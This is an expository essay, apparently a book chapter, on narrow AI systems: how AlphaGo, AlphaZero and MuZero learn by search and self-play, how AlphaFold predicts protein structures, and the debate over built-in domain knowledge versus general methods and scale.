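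Modern engines still examine far more positions than human players, who consider a handful of continuations. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second. It chooses which lines to search mostly by using quick tests that programmers have tuned over many thousands of games, which is very unlike a player's sense of which plans are worth thinking about. Searching so many positions makes up for many of the individual mistakes.

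The objection is therefore wrong about how the programs work, but their selectivity doesn't bring them closer to general cognition. Stockfish's selection methods depend on facts about chess. The null move, for example, is useful because having a turn is nearly always an advantage in chess. In draughts, players are often forced into moves that damage their own position, so a program that used the null move to drop branches would often drop the wrong ones.

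## Go and learning by self-play

Programs using alpha-beta search surpassed the best human players at chess, draughts and Othello, but the method never produced a strong Go program. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a different kind of search with neural networks trained to judge positions. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each supplied with less knowledge than its predecessor.

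### Why chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that a typical game has about 150 turns with 250 legal moves at each, far more than in chess. That makes about 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of moves, a number with 360 digits.

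The number of moves was only part of the difficulty. To search eight turns of Go, alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering must examine 2 × 250⁴ − 1 end positions, or about 7.8 billion, compared with 3 million for chess. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take 39 seconds instead of 0.015, a long delay that faster computers could have reduced.

Scoring the positions was harder. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a crude but useful score. Go stones all have the same value, and whether a group will survive may depend on moves a hundred turns later. Before AlphaGo, researchers generally believed that a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach.

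A program can use **rollouts** instead of judging a position directly. In each rollout, it plays from the position to the end of the game with quick, partly random moves and records who wins. A single result is weak evidence, but the average of many gives an estimate. Programs that used rollouts became superhuman at backgammon and Scrabble, but only reached weak amateur level at Go. **Monte Carlo tree search**, which appeared in 2006, adds a tree that grows fastest along the moves that have done well so far. Plaat recalls that the method upset researchers who, like him, had grown up with minimax, because it deliberately leaves some moves unexamined. Monte Carlo tree search raised Go programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years.

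### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo needed a way to pick out promising moves and a way to score positions. DeepMind's training had four parts.

- *Imitating people.* A policy network with 13 layers learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not met in training, it gave the expert's move 57% of the time. The best earlier result was 44%.
- *A quick substitute.* A much simpler policy, for use in rollouts, got only 24% right but took 2 millionths of a second per move, where the policy network took 3 thousandths.
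- *Self-play.* A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less. The result beat the original network in over 80% of games.
- *Scoring positions.* A value network learned to predict who would win from a given position if the self-play network played both sides.

AlphaGo's value network at first predicted the results of new games poorly. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised how those games had ended. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then used the self-play network to generate 30 million separate games and trained the value network on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo started from human games, but its evaluation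 of positions depended on self-play.

### How the search picks a move

Each *simulation* starts at the present position and moves down the tree of positions that the program has examined so far. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took move a from position s.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
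- N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried.

When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program scores the position there. AlphaGo did this by averaging the value network's prediction and the result of a rollout. The program then updates Q and N for every move along the path. Once a new position has had enough visits, the program adds it to the tree and uses the policy network to assign probabilities to the moves from it.

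Suppose c is 1, results range from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves. Then √N(s) is 10.

| Move | Q | P | N(s,a) | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.50 × 10/71 = 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.30 × 10/26 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 × 10/6 = 0.33 | 0.43 |

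The next simulation tries C, which has the worst average and the lowest probability, because only five simulations have tried it. If the result is −0.2, C's average drops to 0.05 and its total to 0.34, and the search goes back to A. A result of +0.7 would raise C's total to 0.49, and the search would try C again. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits could be luck and a move only gets many visits if its results stay good.

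The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trained the other network to concentrate on the single best one.

### AlphaGo's matches

AlphaGo, running on a single computer, won 494 of 495 games against other leading Go programs at five seconds per move. In October 2015 a version running on many computers beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

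The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul the following March had larger networks, and its value network had learned from games that the full program played using search. Lyre (2019) describes in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* how the program's 37th move in the second game went against very old Go wisdom, confused Lee and soon proved crucial to its win. AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in a match in 2017.

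AlphaGo's designers did not program it to partition the board, which McCarthy had thought a Go program would need to do.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. It dropped rollouts and hand-designed input features. A single network took in the board and its recent history, and produced move probabilities p and a prediction v of the game's result. Its training repeated the following steps.

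1. The program plays against itself, starting with random weights. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. This brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to π.
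4. If the updated network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over the self-play.

The method works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search uses 40% of its simulations on it, training moves the network's probability towards 40%. The next search then starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

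After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using four of Google's specialised TPU chips against its opponent's 48. A larger version that trained for 40 days won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero did not play people in these tests, so the claim that it was superhuman rests on its wins against programs that had beaten them.

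AlphaGo Zero did not need human games, but dropping them accounts for at most a modest part of its improvement over the Lee version, which it beat 100–0. It also had a better network design, and Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same design but started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed inputs. In DeepMind's own rating pool, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, Master 4,858 and the Lee version 3,739. Master therefore had more than three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's rating lead over the Lee version.

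Early in training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, capturing stones greedily. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer new variations of its own. But it learned *ladders*, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn, only much later in training. The final network also depended heavily on search, and its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 without it.

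### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero's designers had still exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change a position's value, which let them turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed this trick and allowed for draws. They called the program AlphaZero and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each. AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of the three, with one minute per move.

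| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | AlphaZero's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million games in 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million games in 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 60 | none | 40 | 21 million games in 34 hours |

The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, while Stockfish and Elmo ran on 64 processor threads, so equal time did not mean equal computing power. AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 at chess correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points under these conditions. AlphaZero clearly beat the Stockfish of the time, but the match doesn't show how it would perform against the far stronger versions released since.

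AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search method was also better suited to a neural network. Alpha-beta search, a form of minimax, passes the most extreme scores up the tree, including the largest errors, while Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores, so errors tend to cancel. At the time, chess programs that combined alpha-beta with neural networks could not compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluation. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network that is fast enough, so averaging helped AlphaZero but isn't essential for strong chess.

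Researchers still dispute how much knowledge of the games DeepMind built into AlphaZero, and others have looked inside its network for human chess concepts.

### Why self-play works in these games

Self-play needs a way to produce games and a way to tell who won. A *perfect simulator*, a program that applies the rules exactly, can produce millions of games without human players, and every position in them could occur in a real game.

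Because each game of Go has a clear winner, the program can learn without a teacher. Even games between players who move at random produce results, and the network can learn from them which final positions tend to be wins. It can then learn to recognise the positions that lead to those, and so on back through the game.

DeepMind needed a reliable way to determine who had won a game of Go. People normally stop playing when they agree on who controls which areas, but the usual scoring rules are not well defined if play stops before the borders are settled, as it often would with an untrained network. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position, and limited each game to 722 moves.

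A program can play millions of games against itself and still rarely encounter certain kinds of position, as later attacks on the Go program KataGo showed.

### MuZero: search without the rules

The next program, MuZero, was a test of whether the search needs a perfect simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules and replace all three with predictions from a network.

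- *The next position.* AlphaZero's simulator computed the board after each imagined move. MuZero turns the present position into a list of numbers, and a network predicts how an imagined move would change them.
- *Legal moves.* AlphaZero's search considered only legal moves throughout the tree. MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to play. Further down the tree, it relies on its network having learned to give illegal moves very little probability.
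- *The end of the game.* AlphaZero stopped a simulation when the game was over and used the actual result. MuZero may carry on past that point, and its network has to go on predicting the same result.

Training rewards the network only for predicting good moves, the eventual result and any points scored along the way. The numbers it uses to represent a position therefore do not have to describe the board, and can leave out whatever does not affect these predictions.

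MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and outscored R2D2, the best earlier system, in 42 of them. Its median Atari score was about 20 times that of human testers.

MuZero is a partial exception to the earlier point that small errors in predicting the next position make deep search unreliable. In Go, searches with its learned model worked as well as searches with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even when they ran for up to ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. An imperfect model can therefore support deep search, at least where the rules are fixed and there is no limit on practice games. In Atari, however, extra search stopped helping much beyond around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. Schrittwieser and colleagues also left chance events to future work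 and did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

They describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true only of its lookahead. Before each move, the environment still gave it the actual position and the list of legal moves. It also supplied the result of each game, or the points as they came in. So someone still had to write a program that enforced the rules, and MuZero learned by playing millions of moves inside it. At chess, the designers also let the network see the last 100 positions instead of 8, so that it could predict draws correctly. (A chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress, which is 100 positions.)

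### General algorithms and general systems

A learning algorithm is general if it can train systems for many different tasks, even if each of those systems can do only one. AlphaZero's algorithm trained networks to master chess, shogi and Go almost unchanged, but each network is narrow because it plays only its own game. The chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board and gives probabilities for 362, so a Go position does not fit the chess network's input.

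To get AlphaZero to play draughts, someone would have to write a simulator, decide how to represent the board and moves, and start training again from random weights, so nothing the chess network learned would carry over.

Lyre calls DeepMind's systems "remarkable steps towards General AI". He classes Deep Blue as narrow and AlphaZero as "potentially generalizable", though still a long way from real general intelligence because someone has to specify its goal. But he is comparing a finished program, Deep Blue, with a learning method, and once AlphaZero has been trained to play chess, the resulting player is as narrow as Deep Blue.

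There is still a good case for Lyre's description. Adapting a traditional chess engine to another game takes a great deal of expert work, most of which AlphaZero replaces with computing time. This also weakens Chollet's point that a chess program's intelligence belongs to its engineers, since AlphaZero's engineers supplied the learning algorithm but none of its chess strategy. People also have to learn chess, and if general intelligence is largely the ability to learn new tasks, an algorithm that learns three hard games is progress towards it, even if no single network plays all three.

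One argument against calling AlphaZero a general learner is that it learned each game from scratch, while people build on what they already know. A chess player who takes up shogi already understands checkmate, threats and sacrifices, and can read a book about the rest. AlphaZero started shogi from random moves and needed 24 million games. Chess, shogi and Go are also much alike, in that each has two players, no hidden information, no chance and an undisputed result. Success at all three is therefore weak evidence about tasks that lack these features.

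AlphaZero was a step towards more general learning algorithms. Their usefulness for building a generally intelligent system depends on whether they can learn without a simulator or a clear winner, and whether what they learn on one task can help with the next. MuZero reduced the need for a simulator, but neither program used what it had learned in chess to play shogi.

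## Protein structure prediction and what "superhuman" means there

People designed chess, Go and shogi to have exact rules and undisputed results. Narrow systems have also done very well at protein structure prediction, a problem that nobody designed.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape leaves a small pocket for a molecule containing iron, and oxygen can attach to the iron and come off again.

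The task is to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Researchers can also determine a structure by experiment, for instance by crystallising the protein and recording how X-rays scatter off the crystal, but a single structure can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had revealed the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

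### The CASP contests and the GDT score

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP. According to CASP's *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to solve. Entrants submit predictions before the structures become public, so no program can have trained on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the structures. In 2024, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 predictions.

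A common measure of accuracy at CASP is the *global distance test*, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100)/4 = 83. An amino acid that is 9 ångströms out lowers the score no more than one that is 40 out, so one badly placed loose end of the chain doesn't ruin the score.

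### How AlphaFold 2 works

Researchers long tried to predict structures by simulating the physical forces on the atoms, but this never became accurate enough. The alternative was to use evidence from evolution. AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences of related proteins from other organisms and lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column.

Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because position 12 has a positive charge and position 57 a negative one. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and weaken the fold. The mutated protein is more likely to survive in evolution if position 57 also changes.

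| Related protein | Position 12 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative |
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | positive |
| D | negative | positive |

Positions that touch therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. *Starting at Go*, a history of the field's turn to machine learning, calls this one of the field's foundational ideas. The evidence is noisy, because related organisms also share changes inherited from a common ancestor, and two positions may vary together only because both touch a third. AlphaFold's network learned which patterns matter, rather than following a formula programmed by its designers. It learned partly by restoring amino acids that they had hidden or altered in the aligned sequences during training.

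AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on finding enough related sequences for the protein it is predicting. Jumper and colleagues report that its accuracy drops substantially below about 30 aligned sequences, while going beyond 100 helps little. When they removed two large sequence databases, the average GDT score on CASP proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

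The next stage is the *Evoformer*, a stack of 48 network blocks that work on two tables. One table has a row for each related protein and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, with numbers that describe how the two relate. Each block uses each table to update the other. For example, if columns 12 and 57 vary together, the entry for that pair can change, which then affects what information the network takes from the aligned sequences.

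The pairs also have to be consistent with each other. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances d between them must satisfy

d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k)

If amino acid i is 5 ångströms from j, and j is 6 from k, then i and k can be at most 11 apart. If the network's entries for these pairs imply that i and k are 20 apart, at least one entry is wrong. The Evoformer's *triangle updates* revise the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of the triangle, for every possible third amino acid. The network doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality, but this design makes it easier to learn. The design is a clear case of building domain structure into a network, though simpler architectures have since raised doubts about how much of that structure the task needs.

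The *structure module* then produces the atoms' positions. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle, starts with all the triangles at the same point and facing the same way, and repeatedly moves and turns them, guided by the pair table. It lets the links of the chain break while it does this, so that it can correct one part without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs any unrealistic bonds, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

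AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, which its designers call *recycling*. Four passes through 48 blocks produce 192 intermediate stages. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show what the network would predict at each stage. For a protein called LmrP, it had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly all the stages. This is a little like a chess program searching longer in a hard position, but AlphaFold revises a single answer and doesn't compare alternatives.

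The last output is pLDDT, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It predicts how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match the experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. Its correlation with the true accuracy was 0.76, and an average confidence of 90 for a chain corresponded to a true score of about 89. A biologist can therefore often tell, without doing the experiment, which predictions to distrust.

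### The result at CASP14

DeepMind had already won CASP13 in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, which predicted distances between amino acids and then fitted a structure to them. AlphaFold 2 was a completely new design, and its lead in the 2020 contest, CASP14, was much larger. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8. For all atoms, including the side chains, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. (These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.)

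David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review that uses AlphaFold's predictions, gives the totals in CASP's ranking as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for Baker's group. These are almost certainly sums of standardised scores, which measure how far each entry was above or below the average. The review describes them as sums of GDT scores, but the ranking excluded values below −2, and GDT scores can't be negative.

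AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the CASP contest. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in its training data, its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. That is somewhat worse than its CASP result, but this test used whole chains, in which a small error in how two parts fit together can shift many atoms.

### AlphaFold 3 and diffusion

Most proteins work by attaching to something else, but AlphaFold 2 could represent only chains of amino acids. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. It also replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer, which works mainly on the table of pairs (*The transformative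 impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*).

The larger change is a *diffusion* module, which replaces the structure module. Designers train such a module by shifting the atoms of known structures by random amounts and teaching the network to recover the original positions. The shifts range from slight to large enough to erase the structure. To make a prediction, the module starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness in many small steps. The early steps settle the overall arrangement and the later ones the fine detail.

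Diffusion suits the wider task because it moves atoms, which every molecule has. The old module moved amino acids, so it was limited to proteins. Each run starts from a different cloud, so a user can make many predictions and keep the one with the highest confidence. However, diffusion always produces a definite structure, even for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The overview *AlphaFold3* lists flexible and disordered regions among the program's remaining difficulties.

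### Successors in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained weights confidential, and now releases them only for certain non-commercial uses. This gave others a reason to build open versions. Understanding AI reports that drug companies, not wanting to depend on Google, funded OpenFold, an academic project that reproduces AlphaFold's methods and publishes everything. A group of these companies has since trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their own structures. According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which relays a report in *Nature*, the resulting model far outperformed models trained on public data, which contain few examples of proteins attached to drug-like molecules.

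The research organisation Biohub released another open model, ESMFold2, in May 2026. It also released ESMC, a model that learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50% of antibody–antigen complexes acceptably from a single sequence, while AlphaFold 3 predicted 47% using alignments of related sequences. Both figures have a margin of error of 2 points, so the lead is slim, but doing as well without the alignment is a real advance. Making 1,000 predictions for each complex and keeping the most confident raised ESMFold2's rate from 49% to 65%, which still leaves about a third wrong.

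Isomorphic Labs has a newer system, IsoDDE. In November 2026, *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that a start-up called SimpleX had beaten both IsoDDE and AlphaFold 3 with a model that combines written reasoning with structure prediction. The claim accompanied a product launch, and a good result at CASP would be much more convincing.

The first results of CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and chooses among their predictions. The report relies on the centre's own account and gives only rankings, and a team can come first in a category that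 remains largely unsolved.

HWSW's *Leállította a Nobel-díjat nyert AlphaFold-projektet a Google Deepmind*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had disbanded the original AlphaFold team and shifted its remaining research resources to Gemini, its general-purpose model.

General-purpose models are still poor at this task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's language models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code, but were weak at predicting complete structures. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives the models' average TM-scores, which measure how closely two structures match on a scale from 0 to 1.

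| Model | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2 | 0.93 |

Two unrelated proteins typically score about 0.17, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 therefore did no better than chance, and even the best of the three models usually gets the fold wrong. The same models can still design proteins, because many different proteins would work and a designer needs to find only one, while a prediction has to match the structure found by experiment. Even so, only 35 of the 322 proteins made from GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets, and specialised models had helped to finish and select them.

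*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 general coding agents on proteins from CASP16, without letting them use other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had an average GDT score of 56.9 when it could consult databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure. When a search found no such relative, their scores were less than half of AlphaFold 3's. The agents seem to be much better at adapting a known structure than at working out a new one.

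### Better than whom?

According to 机器之心, John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, has called structure predictors superhuman. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at the top of their scale of AI performance. But beating an unaided person at structure prediction would mean very little, because nobody can read a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down the positions of a few thousand atoms.

There is excellent evidence that AlphaFold 2 surpassed earlier programs. At CASP14, it beat teams of specialists who were using the best software they could build. In that sense it outperformed human experts with their tools, which is a far more demanding standard than outperforming people alone, though the comparison is limited to the methods of 2020.

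Comparing AlphaFold with laboratory experiments is harder. Jumper and colleagues describe its CASP14 predictions as competitive with experimental structures in a majority of cases. This kind of test cannot show that the predictions are better, because it treats the experimental structure as correct. A difference between the two counts against the prediction even when the experiment is wrong. Experimental mistakes are one reason for leaving out the worst-fitting 5% when measuring error.

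AlphaFold is faster than experimental methods. It predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, and DeepMind and its partners have published more than 214 million predicted structures. For a biologist who would otherwise have no structure, speed may matter more than an extra half-ångström of accuracy.

I would therefore claim only that AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single proteins more accurately than any earlier method, and often about as accurately as an experiment. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 contest, calls the problem nearly solved for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold as a unit. At least one group predicted each fold correctly. CASP also saw signs of a plateau that year and lists several areas where experiments remain clearly better.

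- *Drugs and other small molecules.* Predictions of how they attach to proteins often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when there is little similar data to learn from.
- *Immune complexes.* CASP calls antibodies attached to their targets a major failure area for current methods.
- *RNA and DNA.* Deep learning was usually no better than older methods in 2024, and both failed badly without a similar known structure.
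- *Proteins that change shape.* Many have two or more forms, and an experiment can sometimes capture each of them.

### Solved structures in place of a simulator

Protein structure prediction is well defined in some of the ways a game is. The input is a string of letters from a 20-letter alphabet, the output is a list of coordinates, and the score measures how far they are from the experimental ones. There is no opponent who might adapt, and the laws of physics don't change, so a structure that a laboratory solved in 1990 was still a valid training example in 2020.

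Protein structure prediction has no fast, exact simulator. Simulating the forces on even a moderate-sized protein takes too much computing, and the available models of those forces are not accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero could finish a game and apply the scoring rules to see who had won, but checking whether a predicted structure is right requires an experiment.

AlphaFold 2 trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers have deposited the results of decades of laboratory work. If each of the 100,000 proteins with known structures had taken six months, they would represent 50,000 years of work. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, produced 4.9 million games in three days. Since AlphaFold's designers could not generate more answers at will, they had a strong reason to build in knowledge such as the triangle updates, and Jumper and colleagues credit this kind of design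 with helping the network learn efficiently from limited data. The billions of known protein sequences also helped greatly. They are cheap to collect, and each comes from a protein that worked well enough for some organism to survive.

AlphaFold 2's closest equivalent to self-play was a second round of training. Its designers used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences and kept the most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch on a mix of 75% these predictions and 25% real structures. This improved accuracy considerably. But no rule had confirmed that the predictions were correct, so the new network could learn from confident mistakes. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the rules determine who won each game. I doubt that AlphaFold could have kept improving by repeating the process.

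The task is also not fully self-contained, because a protein's shape can depend on things its sequence does not specify. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so its predictions often account for binding partners missing from its input. In one CASP14 protein, it correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion, although it could not represent zinc. It was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different chains.

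### What AlphaFold leaves out

AlphaFold outputs atomic positions and estimates of their accuracy. From the sequence of myoglobin, it can predict the shape of a pocket in the protein, but a biologist has to work out that the pocket is for storing oxygen. Often the structure of one protein isn't enough to work out what it does. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist who worked on AlphaFold, told The Scientist in *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* that biology "really happens when things come together".

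The network may contain information related to function, since proteins with similar sequences often do similar jobs. But its designers did not train it to report what a protein is for, and its predictions don't require any notion of a cell, an illness or a patient. It also doesn't model how a protein folds over time. The 192 intermediate stages are steps in a calculation and need not resemble the path a real chain takes. Whether AlphaFold has learned physics or relies largely on memorized similar structures is a separate dispute.

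AlphaFold also shows little transfer. A chemist who understands why two parts of a protein attract each other can apply the same idea to RNA or to a drug. AlphaFold 2 could not model either one, and its designers had to change the architecture and train a new network, AlphaFold 3, to do so.

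## Built-in domain knowledge compared with general architectures and scale

AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 both learned from examples, but their designers also built in a good deal of knowledge, such as the rules of chess and the geometry of triangles. Researchers disagree about how much built-in knowledge a narrow system needs, and how much a general-purpose network could learn given enough data and computing power. If general-purpose networks are enough, building new narrow systems will take much less expert work.

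### Where designers put domain structure

Domain structure, meaning knowledge of one task that designers build in, can go in four places.

- *The architecture.* Designers can connect the parts of a network in a way that suits one kind of problem.
- *The input representation.* They choose what the network receives and in what form, which can make some patterns much easier to find.
- *The training data or teacher.* A network that learns to copy the judgements of an expert or another program can pick up some of the knowledge behind them.
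- *The search procedure or simulator.* A program that can apply the exact rules of its task doesn't have to learn them.

| | AlphaZero at chess | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns all over the board | triangle updates, and rigid pieces for the protein's backbone |
| Input representation | an 8-by-8 board with the pieces and recent positions | aligned sequences of related proteins |
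| Training data or teacher | its own games, with results determined by the rules | laboratory structures, plus an earlier network's confident predictions |
| Search or simulator | Monte Carlo tree search with an exact simulator | no simulator, and no comparison of alternative structures |

It is worth checking each place separately, because designers who remove knowledge from one often put it back in another.

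### The bitter lesson and the case against it

The best-known argument for building in very little domain knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if the amount available to them will stay fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it outperforms the specialised one. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about things like space, objects and symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such structure.

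Sutton uses chess as one of his examples, recalling that researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. But Deep Blue also relied on a great deal of chess knowledge that people had supplied, so it fits his argument less well than AlphaZero does.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. His 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero started with tree search, convolutional layers, the structure of the board, the rules, and a procedure that exploited the symmetries of Go. Its designers also knew the game well,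 and they included Fan Hui, whom the first AlphaGo had beaten.

Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games, which had no tree search and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he offers no evidence. He assumes that the system couldn't have mastered Go unaltered, and infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to what its designers built in. This limited inference is sound, and AlphaGo Zero's results support it, since the program was far weaker without search.

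MuZero later weakened one part of Marcus's case by learning Go without using the rules in its lookahead. But it still used tree search, which Marcus considered the most important difference from the Atari system.

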